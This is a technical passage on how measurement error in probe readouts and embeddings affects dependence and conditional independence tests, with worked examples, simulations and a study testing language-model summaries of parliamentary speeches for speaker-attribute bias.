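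Suppose X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Averaging over the unseen values of X and Y then gives

P(x̂, ŷ | z) = [Σ_x P(x̂ | x, z) P(x | z)] · [Σ_y P(ŷ | y, z) P(y | z)] = P(x̂ | z) · P(ŷ | z),

so the readouts are conditionally independent too. A true independence survives the error.

When the targets are dependent, the *data-processing inequality* limits how dependent the readouts can be. It uses mutual information, written I, which is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The information that X and X̂ jointly carry about Y can be split in two ways:

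I(X; Y | Z) + I(X̂; Y | X, Z) = I(X̂; Y | Z) + I(X; Y | X̂, Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because once X and Z are known the readout adds nothing about Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore I(X̂; Y | Z) ≤ I(X; Y | Z). Repeating the step to replace Y with Ŷ gives

I(X̂; Ŷ | Z) ≤ I(X; Y | Z),

and leaving out Z throughout gives the plain form, I(X̂; Ŷ) ≤ I(X; Y). For normal variables, the drop in correlation from 0.30 to 0.19 is a drop in information from 0.068 to 0.028 bits.

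The assumption allows the error to depend on the target, as misclassification does, and even on Z. Suppose a good mood raises the output of both opinion probes. This creates no dependence in a test that holds the exact mood fixed, because the test compares only diners in the same mood, but it would create dependence in a test of X against Y that ignores mood. However, the assumption rules out a food probe that responds to praise for the service.

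A valid test keeps its false positive rate because the readouts satisfy the null hypothesis whenever the targets do. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, simulated ordinary regressions with two noisy predictors, only one of which affected the outcome. When the true predictors were uncorrelated and both readouts had a reliability of 0.90, the test of the irrelevant predictor rejected in 4.5–5.4% of runs at every sample size from 50 to 1,000. This rate rose well above 5% when the true predictors were strongly correlated, a case the rule excludes because the conditioning variable is noisy.

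Whether a test is valid depends on the data. *Conditional Independence Testing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) cites a proof that no conditional independence test can control false positives for every null distribution and still have useful power. Every practical test therefore relies on assumptions about the data, and a readout can violate them even when its target does not. For example, a partial correlation removes only the linear effect of Z. In the original fork, where the opinions are independent given mood, the partial correlation is zero. If each probe outputs only whether its opinion is above or below average, the probability of "above" follows an S-shaped curve in mood, so removing the linear effect leaves some of mood's influence behind. The partial correlation between these readouts is about 0.02, although they are independent given mood. With 10,000 reviews, the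 test would find a dependence about half the time. This error comes from the test's assumption of linearity, and a test that allows for curved relationships would avoid it.

Measurement error can also increase a statistic even when it removes information. If X is a standard normal variable and Y = X², the two are uncorrelated even though X determines Y. A faulty probe that outputs |X| instead of X loses the sign, but its output has a correlation of 0.94 with Y. A correlation test would therefore detect the dependence using the faulty probe's output but miss it using X itself.

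However, the best test on the targets is at least as powerful as any test on the readouts. A researcher who had the targets could add artificial noise with the same distribution as the readout error and then run the readout test, with the same power and false positive rate.

These arguments compare a noisy readout with a perfect one. Comparing more noise with less is harder, because doubling an error is not always the same as adding further independent error. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the error is also +1 or −1, the readout is 0 half the time, which gives no information about X. If the error is +2 or −2, the readout is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and each value identifies X exactly. Reliability fell from 0.5 to 0.2, but the information about X increased. This cannot happen with normal errors, because a larger normal error is equivalent to a smaller one plus independent normal noise.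 *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (2025) proves a related result for errors of any shape. It ranks how nearly one variable is a function of others, and scaling up an independent additive error always lowers the rank if the noisy variable has a continuous distribution.

### Kernel measures of dependence

Many tests for dependence of any form use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is built from kernels, functions that score how similar two values are. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian, are translation-invariant, meaning that the score depends only on the difference between the values. If the kernel is fixed and translation-invariant, additive error can only shrink HSIC.

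The proof uses the *characteristic function* of a variable, φ_X(s) = E[exp(isX)], which describes its distribution as a mixture of waves of different frequencies s. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions. With X̂ = X + U and Ŷ = Y + V, therefore,

φ_X̂Ŷ(s, t) − φ_X̂(s) φ_Ŷ(t) = φ_U(s) φ_V(t) · [φ_XY(s, t) − φ_X(s) φ_Y(t)].

The bracket on the right is zero at all frequencies exactly when X and Y are independent. For translation-invariant kernels, the squared HSIC is the integral of the squared magnitude of this difference over all frequencies, weighted by the kernel's non-negative spectral measure. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* (2024) uses the spectral measure in the same way. Characteristic functions never exceed 1 in absolute value, so the error multiplies the squared difference at each frequency by a factor of at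 most 1. With an exact Z, the same argument applies within each value of Z.

For normal error with variance σ², the factor is exp(−σ²s²/2), which falls quickly as the frequency s rises. With an error variance of 0.43, the factor is 0.81 at s = 1 but only 0.15 at s = 3. Error therefore hides a steady trend much less than it hides a relationship that rises and falls several times over the range of X. The factor never reaches zero, so the dependence remains, and a test that can detect any dependence will still find it with enough data. *Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance* (2017) likewise restricts its analysis to symmetric noise with a positive characteristic function.

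The argument requires the same kernel before and after the error. Researchers often set the kernel's width from the spread of the data, which the error increases. The two HSIC values then use different weights, and HSIC may be larger for the readouts than for the error-free variables.

Distance covariance, a related measure based on the distances between observations, has the same form with different weights. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) notes that no translation-invariant kernel reproduces those weights. They are still non-negative, so independent noise cannot increase distance covariance either. Noise can increase distance *correlation*, which divides the covariance by a measure of each variable's spread. Çamkiran (2023), in *The maximum distance covariance of bounded random vectors*, gives an example with two discrete variables.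 Adding 0.1 to each, independently with probability 1/5, raises their distance correlation from 0.5102 to 0.5126, because the noise reduces the denominator proportionally more than the numerator. Çamkiran proposes dividing by the range of each variable instead, which gives a measure that noise cannot raise.

A permutation test compares the observed value with values from shuffled data, so the choice of denominator does not matter. Shuffling one variable leaves both denominators unchanged, and distance covariance and distance correlation therefore give the same p-value. A fall in HSIC does not by itself establish a loss of power, because the error also lowers the HSIC values in shuffled data. The guarantee about power comes from the argument in which a researcher adds noise to the targets.

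### Do noisy readouts exaggerate effects?

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) explained in an interview that a significant result from a noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate, and can even have the wrong sign. In *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, published in *Science* in 2017, Eric Loken and Gelman criticized the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that an effect found despite noisy measurements must really be even larger. Ulrich Schimmack disputed the article's simulation in several posts on his blog, Replication Index.

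Loken and Gelman simulated two variables with a true slope of 0.15 and added noise to both, which gave each a reliability of 0.8. They ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size from 50 to 3,050. Among the runs in which the noisy data gave a significant result, that result was stronger than the noise-free result from the same run more than half the time in samples of 50, but seldom in large samples.

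In Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis*, Schimmack repeated the simulation 10,000 times with samples of 50 and found the same pattern. The noisy estimate was larger in 59% of the 1,420 runs where the noisy result was significant, while the noise-free estimate was larger in 81% of the 1,937 runs where the noise-free result was significant. Selection inflates whichever estimate has to pass the threshold, so selecting on only one of them biases the comparison toward finding that estimate larger.

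Schimmack instead imagined two laboratories that study the same correlation of 0.15 in separate samples of 50 and publish only significant results. Lab A measures the outcome with a reliability of 0.8 and Lab B with a reliability of 0.5. When he paired their significant results, Lab A had the larger estimate in 51% of pairs and Lab B in 49%, a difference well within chance. In a more extreme version, with samples of 20 and reliabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, the lab with the better measure had the larger estimate in 54% of pairs. Schimmack gives the expected correlations in the first version as 0.12 and 0.075, but this overstates the attenuation. Only the outcome is measured with error, so the true correlation should be multiplied by the square root of the outcome's reliability, which gives 0.134 and 0.106. About 11% of Lab B's runs were significant, which fits 0.106, whereas 0.075 would give about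 8%.

The near-tie occurs because, in a sample of 50, a correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, however reliable the measures are. Every significant estimate from either laboratory is therefore nearly twice the true value or more. In Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman's Simulation Is Not a Fair Comparison*, Schimmack averaged the significant estimates for each measure. The noisy measure never had the higher average, but the gap between the two almost vanished in the smallest samples.

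Without selection, noise lowers the estimates on average at every sample size. Haslbeck, in *Deconstructing 'Measurement error and the replication crisis'*, showed that the expected estimate in Loken and Gelman's set-up is 0.15/1.25 = 0.12 with either 50 or 3,000 observations. Estimates vary more in smaller samples, so about 42% of noisy estimates exceed 0.15 in samples of 50, compared with about 5% in samples of 3,000, by the same approximation as in the sample-size formula.

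Noise exaggerates significant results when the researcher reports an unstandardised slope (the change in the outcome per unit of the predictor). Error in the outcome doesn't change the expected slope, but it makes estimates vary more, so an estimate has to be larger to reach significance. Schimmack concedes this. In his simulation, when both versions of the slope were significant, the noisy one was larger in 90% of cases. A later post, Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong*, reports that noisy estimates are usually smaller even after selection on the noisy result. This is less convincing because its simulation fixes reliability at exactly 0.8 in every sample. In real samples of 50, errors correlate with their targets by chance, and fixing the reliability removes that variation.

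Schimmack is right that measurement noise does not make correlations selected for significance larger than they would be with clean measurements. Loken and Gelman are also right, and Schimmack agrees, that a significant correlation from a small, noisy study is not a lower limit on the true correlation. Applying Spearman's correction to such a correlation inflates it further. In samples of 50 where both variables have a reliability of 0.8, the correction raises a barely significant correlation of 0.28 to 0.35, when the true value is 0.15.

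The dispute is about the estimated size of an effect, not the validity of a test. All of these simulations contain a real effect, so none measures false positives, and the false positive rate stays at 5% with independent error. Noise can still make a rejection less convincing by lowering power. Suppose that one in five of the pairs a researcher tests has a true correlation of 0.3, the rest are independent, and each test uses 85 reviews. If the researcher tested the targets themselves, 20% of the rejections would be false. With readouts of reliability 0.7 and 0.6, 32% would be false, because the test would make just as many false rejections but far fewer correct ones.

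## Error in the conditioning variable can create false dependence

When the conditioning variable is itself a readout, measurement error can create false dependence as well as hide real dependence. Suppose diners' opinions of the food and the service are independent given their mood, but a researcher conditions on a readout of mood instead. Diners with the same readout still differ in mood, and the more cheerful ones tend to praise both, so the two opinions stay correlated. The test may then find that the opinions are dependent given mood when they are not, and a larger sample makes this error more likely.

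### Readouts are side branches

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from Z to its readout Ẑ, and no arrow leaves Ẑ. The path X ← Z → Y passes through Z but not Ẑ, so holding Ẑ fixed does not block it. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* notes that a causal effect estimated by holding Ẑ fixed in place of Z is biased at any sample size.

Dai, Spirtes and Zhang (2022) state the general result in *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error*. They assume each variable has one readout and that the errors are independent of each other and of all targets. Two readouts are then d-separated given a set of other readouts only if their targets are d-separated both unconditionally and given the corresponding set of targets.

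The false dependence follows from the rules of d-separation. A readout never lies in the middle of a path, so conditioning on it cannot block one, but it can open a path at a collider because the readout is a descendant of its target. When readouts replace their targets, independences that hold without conditioning can therefore survive, but any that require conditioning are lost.

In a chain of five variables, the two ends are independent given any variable between them, but the readouts of the five variables have no independences at all. With enough data, a causal discovery algorithm that deletes connections when it finds independence would delete none. It would return the same fully connected graph for the chain as for five variables that are all directly connected.

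With less data, the errors can take a different form. Dai and colleagues give the example of factory emissions, which affect air quality, which in turn affects lung health. A researcher measures these using chimney readings, concentrations of fine particles and counts of hospital cases. Even without measurement error, the correlation between emissions and lung health is the weakest of the three because it is the product of the other two. Severe error can therefore make the chimney readings and hospital cases appear unrelated, though both may still correlate visibly with the particle readings. A collider produces this same pattern, and Dai and colleagues point out that a researcher could therefore infer that lung cancer causes air pollution.

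### The size of the false dependence in a fork

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, calculated how large the false dependence is in a linear fork where only Z has error. Let X and Y each have a correlation of r with Z, and let g be the standard deviation of the error divided by the standard deviation of Z. The error does not affect the correlation between X and Y, which is r². It does weaken the correlation of each with the conditioning variable:

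r_XẐ = r_YẐ = r / √(1 + g²).

Substituting these into the formula for a partial correlation gives

(r² − r²/(1 + g²)) / (1 − r²/(1 + g²)) = g²r² / (1 + g² − r²).

Without error, g and the partial correlation are both zero. As the error grows, the partial correlation approaches r², the unconditional correlation, because conditioning on pure noise removes none of the dependence.

In the running example, r is 0.7. If g is 0.5, the mood readout has a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the partial correlation is 0.25 × 0.49 / (1.25 − 0.49) ≈ 0.16 instead of zero. Only a fifth of the readout's variance is error, but a third of the original correlation of 0.49 remains. With 1,000 reviews, a test at the 5% level rejects in about 99.9% of samples. Even a very reliable readout leads to false positives if the sample is large enough:

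| Reliability of mood readout | Partial correlation (true value 0) | Reviews at which the test rejects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 87,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | about 3,700 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | about 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | about 300 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | about 70 |

Error in the opinion readouts partly offsets this false dependence by attenuating the correlations. If all three readouts have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the opinion readouts is 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392, and each correlates 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the mood readout. The partial correlation is then (0.392 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 0.11. A test with 1,000 reviews still rejects conditional independence about 95% of the time.

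The false dependence has a predictable sign. If X and Y have different correlations with Z, the numerator of the partial correlation is the product of those correlations multiplied by the share of error in Ẑ. Mood raises both opinions, so the false partial correlation is positive. If mood raised one and lowered the other, the false partial correlation would be negative. In both cases, it has the same sign as the association the researcher wanted to remove.

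Replacing Ẑ with the best linear estimate of Z does not help, because the estimate is only a rescaled readout. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* notes that no substitute variable computed from the noisy measurement gives the right regression coefficient. Averaging several readouts of mood can reduce the bias, and modelling the error can remove it.

A very noisy readout can make the false dependence easier to detect than the real ones. Suppose the mood readout has a reliability of 0.2 and the opinions are measured without error. The partial correlation between the two opinions given the mood readout is 0.43, while that between one opinion and the mood readout given the other opinion is only 0.19. With 100 reviews, a test detects the false dependence more than 99% of the time and the real one about half the time.

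### Misclassified and rounded conditioning variables

The same problem arises with categorical variables. The earlier mood probe has a reliability of 0.49 and is right on 85% of evenings. Suppose that each opinion matches the mood on 80% of evenings and that the opinions are independent given the true mood. When the probe reads "good", 82% of the moods are good and 18% are bad, so the opinions correlate at 0.25. When it reads "bad", 11% of the moods are good and the correlation is 0.18.

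A researcher can also introduce the error by turning a continuous probe score into a label. If the mood score is perfect but the researcher keeps only whether it is above or below the median, the partial correlation between the opinions is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.16 from a continuous readout with a reliability of 0.8. *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) reports simulations with samples of 200 to 2,000 in which tests that ignore such rounding have much higher false positive rates than tests that account for it.

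### Colliders and direct effects

If the conditioning variable is a collider, error in it hides dependence. Suppose that in another restaurant the two opinions are unrelated but jointly determine an overall rating, C = X + Y + N, where X, Y and the noise N are independent with variance 1. The rating has a variance of 3, so each opinion has a squared correlation of 1/3 with it, and the partial correlation between the opinions is

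(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

Among diners who gave the same rating, those who liked the food less tend to have liked the service more. If the rating readout has reliability λ, its squared correlations with food and service each fall to λ/3, and the partial correlation between food and service becomes −λ/(3 − λ). At a reliability of 0.5, this is −0.2, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 195 reviews, compared with 30 for an error-free readout.

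A researcher who tests a hand-drawn collider on a small sample could wrongly reject the graph. The unconditional correlation still distinguishes the collider from the fork, since it is zero in the collider and 0.49 in the fork.

The conditioning variable Z can also be a common cause of X and Y while one of them affects the other directly. Error in Z then shifts a dependence that already exists. If the direct effect has the same sign as the association through Z, the error makes the direct effect look stronger. If the signs are opposite, the error can hide it or make its sign appear reversed.

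The table gives partial correlations for linear relationships when the noisy readouts have a reliability of 0.8. In the fork, the chain and the two graphs with a direct effect, X and Y each have a correlation of 0.7 with Z.

| Graph | True value | Error in X and Y | Error in Z | Error in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork or chain through Z | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Fork plus a positive direct effect | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
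| Fork plus a negative direct effect | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Collider at Z | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Z related to X only, X and Y independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a positive direct effect and error in all three variables, the result is almost correct because the two biases happen to nearly cancel. With a negative direct effect, error in Z hides the dependence entirely when Z's reliability is about 0.69. At a reliability of 0.5, a true partial correlation of −0.30 appears as +0.12. The last row shows that a noisy Z is harmless if it is unrelated to one of the tested variables, as when a researcher assigns Y at random.

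### How often ordinary regression gives false positives

Statisticians have known about this problem at least since Samuel Stouffer described it in 1936. In an example from Brunner and Austin, early analyses of Head Start, a US preschool programme, found that children in its summer-only version did worse on a test than children who had not attended, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. Critics replied in 1970 that socioeconomic status was measured with error, so the analyses had not fully controlled for it. According to Brunner and Austin, later analyses that allowed for the error ruled out harm, and the remaining dispute was over whether the programme helped.

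The regressions that Brunner and Austin simulated show how often such false findings occur. The outcome Y depends on Z but not on X, and the analyst tests X in a regression of the exact Y on noisy readouts of X and Z. Brunner and Austin varied the following:

- the sample size, from 50 to 1,000
- the correlation between X and Z, from 0 to 0.90
- the share of the variance of Y that Z explains (25%, 50% or 75%)
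- the reliability of each readout, from 0.50 to 0.95
- the shape of the distributions (normal, uniform, heavy-tailed or skewed)

This gave 7,500 combinations, with 10,000 data sets for each. The false positive rates below are for normal variables when both readouts have a reliability of 0.90 and Z explains half the variance of Y:

| Sample size | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.90 |
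|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 30.7% | 58.6% |
| 500 | 7.8% | 53.2% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 82.7% | 99.1% |

The columns in Brunner and Austin's own table are labelled 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which contradicts the stated design, but the rates fit the design. For example, with 1,000 observations and Z explaining a quarter of the variance, theory predicts a false positive rate of 41% at a correlation of 0.75 and 11% at 0.4. The rate in the column labelled 0.4 is 41%.

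More data makes matters worse because the estimated slope of X converges to the wrong value. If the errors in the two readouts are uncorrelated, this value is

b · Cov(X, Z) · Var(U) / D,

where b is the true slope of Y on Z, U is the error in Ẑ, and D is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the readouts, which is positive. The limit is zero only if Z does not affect Y, X and Z are uncorrelated, or Ẑ has no error. At a correlation of 0.75 in the table above, it is about 0.12. The standard error is about 0.19 with 50 observations and 0.04 with 1,000. The expected slope is therefore less than one standard error from zero in the smaller sample but almost three in the larger one. As the sample grows further, the false positive rate approaches 100%.

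Brunner (2022) averages the false positive rate over all the combinations in *A Big Simulation Study*, a set of lecture slides. The rate rises from 19% with 50 observations to 57% with 1,000. Raising the reliability of Ẑ from 0.50 to 0.95 reduces it from 61% to 14%, while raising the reliability of X̂ by the same amount increases it from 31% to 43%. Improving the food probe but not the mood probe therefore produces more false positives. The shape of the distributions has little effect. These averages do not show how common false positives are in practice, because three of the five correlations in the design are 0.75 or higher.

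The regression can also give a significant result in the wrong direction. In one simulation, Brunner and Austin gave X a negative effect and measured Z with a reliability of 0.50. When the true slope was between about −0.76 and zero, the estimate tended to be positive, and for much of this range the test was often significant. A true slope of −0.5 would appear as about +0.24, by the same algebra as before.

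Measurement error also causes false rejections in other methods. With binary variables and 250 observations, a test of conditional independence in a log-linear model falsely rejected 983 times out of 1,000. Logistic regression did so 957 times and a survival model 994 times. Brunner and Austin chose severe conditions for these demonstrations. In the log-linear example, the conditioning readout was right only 60% of the time (a reliability of 0.04), so conditioning on it barely controlled for the true variable.

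In one of their examples, the false rejections come from the regression's assumption of linearity, as with the earlier probes that output only "above" or "below" average. They replaced Z with its ranks and got 544 false rejections in 1,000 data sets. Ranking a continuous variable keeps essentially all of its information, so X and Y are still independent given the ranks. A more flexible test could avoid these false rejections, but no test that uses only Ẑ can recover information that Ẑ has lost.

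### When an embedding of the conditioning text is good enough

When the conditioning variable is an entire text, a researcher has to condition on an embedding of it. The embedding is a function of the text, so it has no random error, but it can discard information, which affects the test in the same way as random error. Simnacher and colleagues studied this for summaries written by language models, where Z is a speech, X is a model's summary of it, and Y is an attribute of the speaker, such as gender. They call a model biased if its summary contains information about the attribute beyond what the speech contains.

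A summary that a model writes from a speech alone is independent of the attribute given the speech if the model's training data are unrelated to the speeches under test. But a model that saw the speech or other texts by the same speaker in training may have memorised something about the speaker, which can affect its wording. Simnacher and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model that predicts Y by averaging the outcomes of the nearest training examples. Their test rejected about 5% of the time on new data but more often on the training data. The rejection rate was highest when the model averaged the fewest neighbours and so relied most on individual examples.

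The embedding of Z is *sufficient* if it keeps everything the speech reveals about at least one of the tested variables. Writing E for the embedding of Z, this means that either

Y ⊥ Z | E or X ⊥ Z | E,

where X may be the embedding of the summary instead of its full text. Simnacher and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent given the speech, they are also independent given a sufficient embedding. A test that is valid for the embeddings is then valid for the texts.

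The proof is short when the embedding is fixed in advance. Suppose that E keeps everything the speech reveals about Y. Then

P(y | x, z) = P(y | z) = P(y | e).

The first step uses the independence of X and Y given the speech, and the second uses sufficiency. The result is the same for every speech with the embedding e, so averaging over them gives P(y | x, e) = P(y | e). Exchanging X and Y proves the other case. If the researcher learns the embedding from data, the training must not itself create dependence, which using separate texts ensures.

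Sufficiency determines which errors matter. Suppose mood consists of cheerfulness and calmness, and only cheerfulness affects the food opinion. A readout that measures cheerfulness perfectly and ignores calmness is sufficient for the food opinion, even if calmness affects the service opinion. A readout that measures both with a little noise is not sufficient for either opinion.

The theorem covers only one direction. X and Y can be independent given the embedding even when they are dependent given the text. This would happen, for example, if the speaker's gender could be identified from the embedding of a speech but not from the speech itself. Failing to reject independence therefore does not prove that the summary is unbiased.

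Simnacher and colleagues use the projected covariance measure, which tests whether X helps predict the mean of Y given Z. The embedding therefore needs to keep only the information in the speech about the mean of Y. When Y is categorical, that is all the information the speech contains about Y. A learned embedding is unlikely to meet this condition exactly. If it omits a fixed amount of information, the test statistic shifts in proportion to √n, as the t-statistic does in Brunner and Austin's regressions.

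### A simulation with real speeches

To find out how much this matters, Simnacher and colleagues built a simulation from real speeches in the German parliament and their summaries by the model Gemma 4. They generated only the attribute Y artificially, so that they knew whether the independence held:

1. They embedded each speech as 32 numbers with one of two embedding models, Jina or Qwen.
2. They chose a random direction in this space and computed each speech's score along it.
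3. They generated Y from this score plus random variation, which makes Y independent of the summary given the speech. Y was either binary, one of five categories, or continuous.
4. They ran the test with embeddings of the speech that either included or left out the one used to generate Y, on samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

To measure power, they also generated versions of Y that depended on a part of the summary's embedding that the speech's embedding did not linearly predict.

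When Qwen generated a binary Y and the test conditioned on three other embeddings (BGE, Jina and Llama), the false positive rate was 6% at 1,000 speeches, 48% at 5,000 and 86% at 10,000. Simnacher and colleagues lowered the rate at 10,000 to 38% by adding an embedding from a model they trained to predict Y from the speech. When the conditioning set included the Qwen embedding, the rate at 10,000 was at most 12%. With 50 repetitions per setting, the estimate of a true 5% rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 12% is only slightly above what chance would produce.

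The false positive rate was much lower when Jina generated Y. It never exceeded about 13% for either kind of categorical outcome, even when the conditioning set left out Jina. The other embeddings evidently retained most of the relevant information. An embedding's sufficiency therefore depends on which features of the text are related to the outcome, and a researcher cannot judge it from the embedding's general quality.

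The false positive rate in the Qwen case rises with sample size faster than a simple √n shift would predict. A shift that produces 48% at 5,000 speeches would produce about 18% at 1,000 and 73% at 10,000. The rate probably rises faster because the test uses half the sample to learn which feature of the summary predicts Y, and it learns this better from more data. A low false positive rate in a small pilot sample is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a large study.

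Some of the false positives may come from a regression with the wrong shape, as in Brunner and Austin's example with ranks, rather than from missing information. The test removes the effect of the speech with regressions that are linear in the embeddings (logistic regressions for a categorical Y). The score that generated Y is linear in the Qwen embedding but need not be linear in the others. Simnacher and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation cannot separate the two causes. Repeating it with more flexible regressions on the same embeddings would help separate them. Both causes can produce false positives that increase with the sample size. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows, for a kernel test, that a regression error that stays fixed as the sample grows has this effect.

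The results for the continuous outcome suggest that a larger sample can help distinguish temporary regression error from lasting error. When the conditioning set included the generating embedding among several others, the test gave too many false positives at 1,000 speeches but not at 10,000, because the regressions had needed more data. When the set left out the generating embedding, the false positive rate was still too high at 10,000 speeches.

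Adding embeddings makes sufficiency more likely but reduces the test's power. In the Jina version with 1,000 speeches, a test that used only the generating embeddings of the speech and summary detected the real dependence every time, while no test with any other combination detected it more than about 10% of the time. With 5,000 speeches and a binary outcome, tests that included the Jina embeddings along with others detected it in 55–97% of cases.

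A researcher with other texts can run the same kind of simulation before the real test, using the planned sample size and embeddings. A high false positive rate would be a clear warning that the test is unreliable, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because a real attribute may depend on features of the text that none of the simulated outcomes used.

### Results for real summaries

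Simnacher and colleagues then tested the speakers' real gender and party group on about 51,000 and 54,000 speeches, with summaries by Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. All 16 tests, which used four combinations of embeddings, rejected independence. They conclude that the summaries contain information about the speaker's gender and party beyond what the speech contains.

The test statistic depended heavily on the embeddings. The table compares results from four general-purpose embeddings with results from the same four plus a fifth, taken from a model trained to predict the attribute. A statistic above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

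| Attribute | Summarizer | General embeddings | General and trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gemma 4 | 24.7 | 4.2 |
| Gender | Qwen 3.6 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| Party group | Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 11.9 |
| Party group | Qwen 3.6 | 51.3 | 18.3 |

The general embeddings were therefore not sufficient. They left out information in the speech, and this omission produced much of the apparent dependence. The smallest statistic across all 16 tests was 3.5 (p = 0.0002), for gender in the Gemma summaries.

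Even the larger set of embeddings may not be enough. In the simulation, the test still had a false positive rate of 38% at 10,000 speeches when the conditioning set included a trained embedding. This corresponds to an average shift of about 1.3 in the test statistic. If the shift grows with √n, it would be about 3 at 51,000 speeches. A similar loss of information could explain most of the gender result for Gemma, where the statistics range from 3.5 to 4.6 once the conditioning set includes the trained embedding. It is a much less plausible explanation for the party group result, where the corresponding statistics are all above 10.

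Simnacher and colleagues discuss three further explanations. The regressions may be inaccurate, but the statistics should then grow with the number of embedding dimensions, and they do not. The embedding models may have been trained on the speeches, in which case the extra information could come from these models instead of the summarizers. Finally, the test assumes independent observations, but the full corpus contains about 275,000 speeches by only 4,030 speakers. Speeches by the same person share an attribute and often a topic, which can make the test reject too often. The simulation cannot detect this problem because it generates Y separately for each speech instead of once for each speaker.

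## Errors shared between probes

The rule that measurement error hides dependence but does not create it assumes that the errors in X̂ and Ŷ are independent. Probe errors often are not, because researchers usually take both readouts from the same activations. Two unrelated variables can then look dependent even in an unconditional test.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 3* classifies measurement errors by whether they share a cause and whether one variable affects the measurement of another. In the diagrams of *Structural Representation of Measurement Error Bias*, two readouts are connected if their errors share a cause or if an arrow runs from one variable to the other's readout, even if neither variable affects the other.

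### A common disturbance

Suppose S, which is unrelated to either target, shifts both readouts:

X̂ = X + S + U and Ŷ = Y + S + V.

For a food probe and a service probe, S might be the length of the review. Its variance adds directly to the covariance:

Cov(X̂, Ŷ) = Cov(X, Y) + Var(S).

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the same result, with a minus sign if S raises one readout and lowers the other. If X and Y are independent and S accounts for 10% of the variance in each readout, their correlation is 0.1, and a test on 1,000 reviews rejects independence about 89% of the time. The correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares, so shares of 4% and 25% also give 0.1.

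Conditioning on an exact Z increases this false dependence, because Z explains part of the targets but none of S. In the running example, suppose S is the only error and again makes up 10% of each readout's variance. Among diners in the same mood, each opinion has a variance of 0.51 and S has a variance of 0.11. The correlation between the readouts is then 0.11/(0.51 + 0.11) ≈ 0.18, although the opinions are independent given mood.

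Prompt effects cause problems when the prompt changes within the sample. A prompt that shifts every readout by the same amount adds no variance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by language models, where some runs used different versions of the prompt. Estimates from the same run shared that run's deviation, which accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six models.

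Even a fixed wording can affect the readouts, because the direction a probe learns depends on it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, 71% of the variance in the directions was specific to the wordings used, and directions built with different wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37. A food direction and a service direction built with the same wording could therefore share a component unrelated to opinions about either food or service. Any feature of the text that moves activations along this component would shift both readouts.

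### Cross-loading

A probe cross-loads if it also responds to the other target:

X̂ = X + cY.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls it inter-concept leakage when the readout of one concept contains information about another beyond what the true labels contain. If X and Y are independent with variance 1, the correlation between X̂ and Y is c/√(1 + c²). For c = 0.2 this is 0.196, which a test detects 80% of the time with about 200 reviews and almost always with 1,000. If the service probe responds to food just as strongly, the correlation between the two readouts is 0.38.

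Cross-loading can come from the geometry of the representation. Suppose the food opinion X moves activations along a unit vector u and the service opinion Y moves them along a unit vector v. A probe that projects activations onto u outputs X + (u·v)Y, so c is the cosine similarity of u and v. Projecting onto a vector perpendicular to v instead would remove Y, but if u and v are close together, it would also remove most of X, leaving an output with relatively more noise.

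Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured cross-loading on restaurant reviews, with service sentiment as the target. Klein trained linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then applied them to reviews that people had rewritten to change only the sentiment about the food. Two other language models checked the rewrites, and 41% passed both checks. The shift in the service score after rewriting, divided by the gap in that score between reviews with good and bad service, estimates c.

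Even when the two sentiments were uncorrelated in the training data, the most accurate Qwen probes had values from 0.02 to 0.28. The service and food directions overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. For probes that take the difference between the two class means, this overlap predicted the sensitivity to food with an average error of 0.11.

Cross-loading can occur even in a highly accurate probe. In an example adapted from Klein, a target T and a second variable N each equal 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every case with T = 1 above every case with T = 0, so both have a perfect AUC, although the second score also depends on N. Applying a cut-off between 0.5 and 1 to the second score would recover T exactly and remove the cross-loading. In practice the scores of the two classes usually overlap, and N can then affect which label a borderline text receives.

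### Correlated training labels

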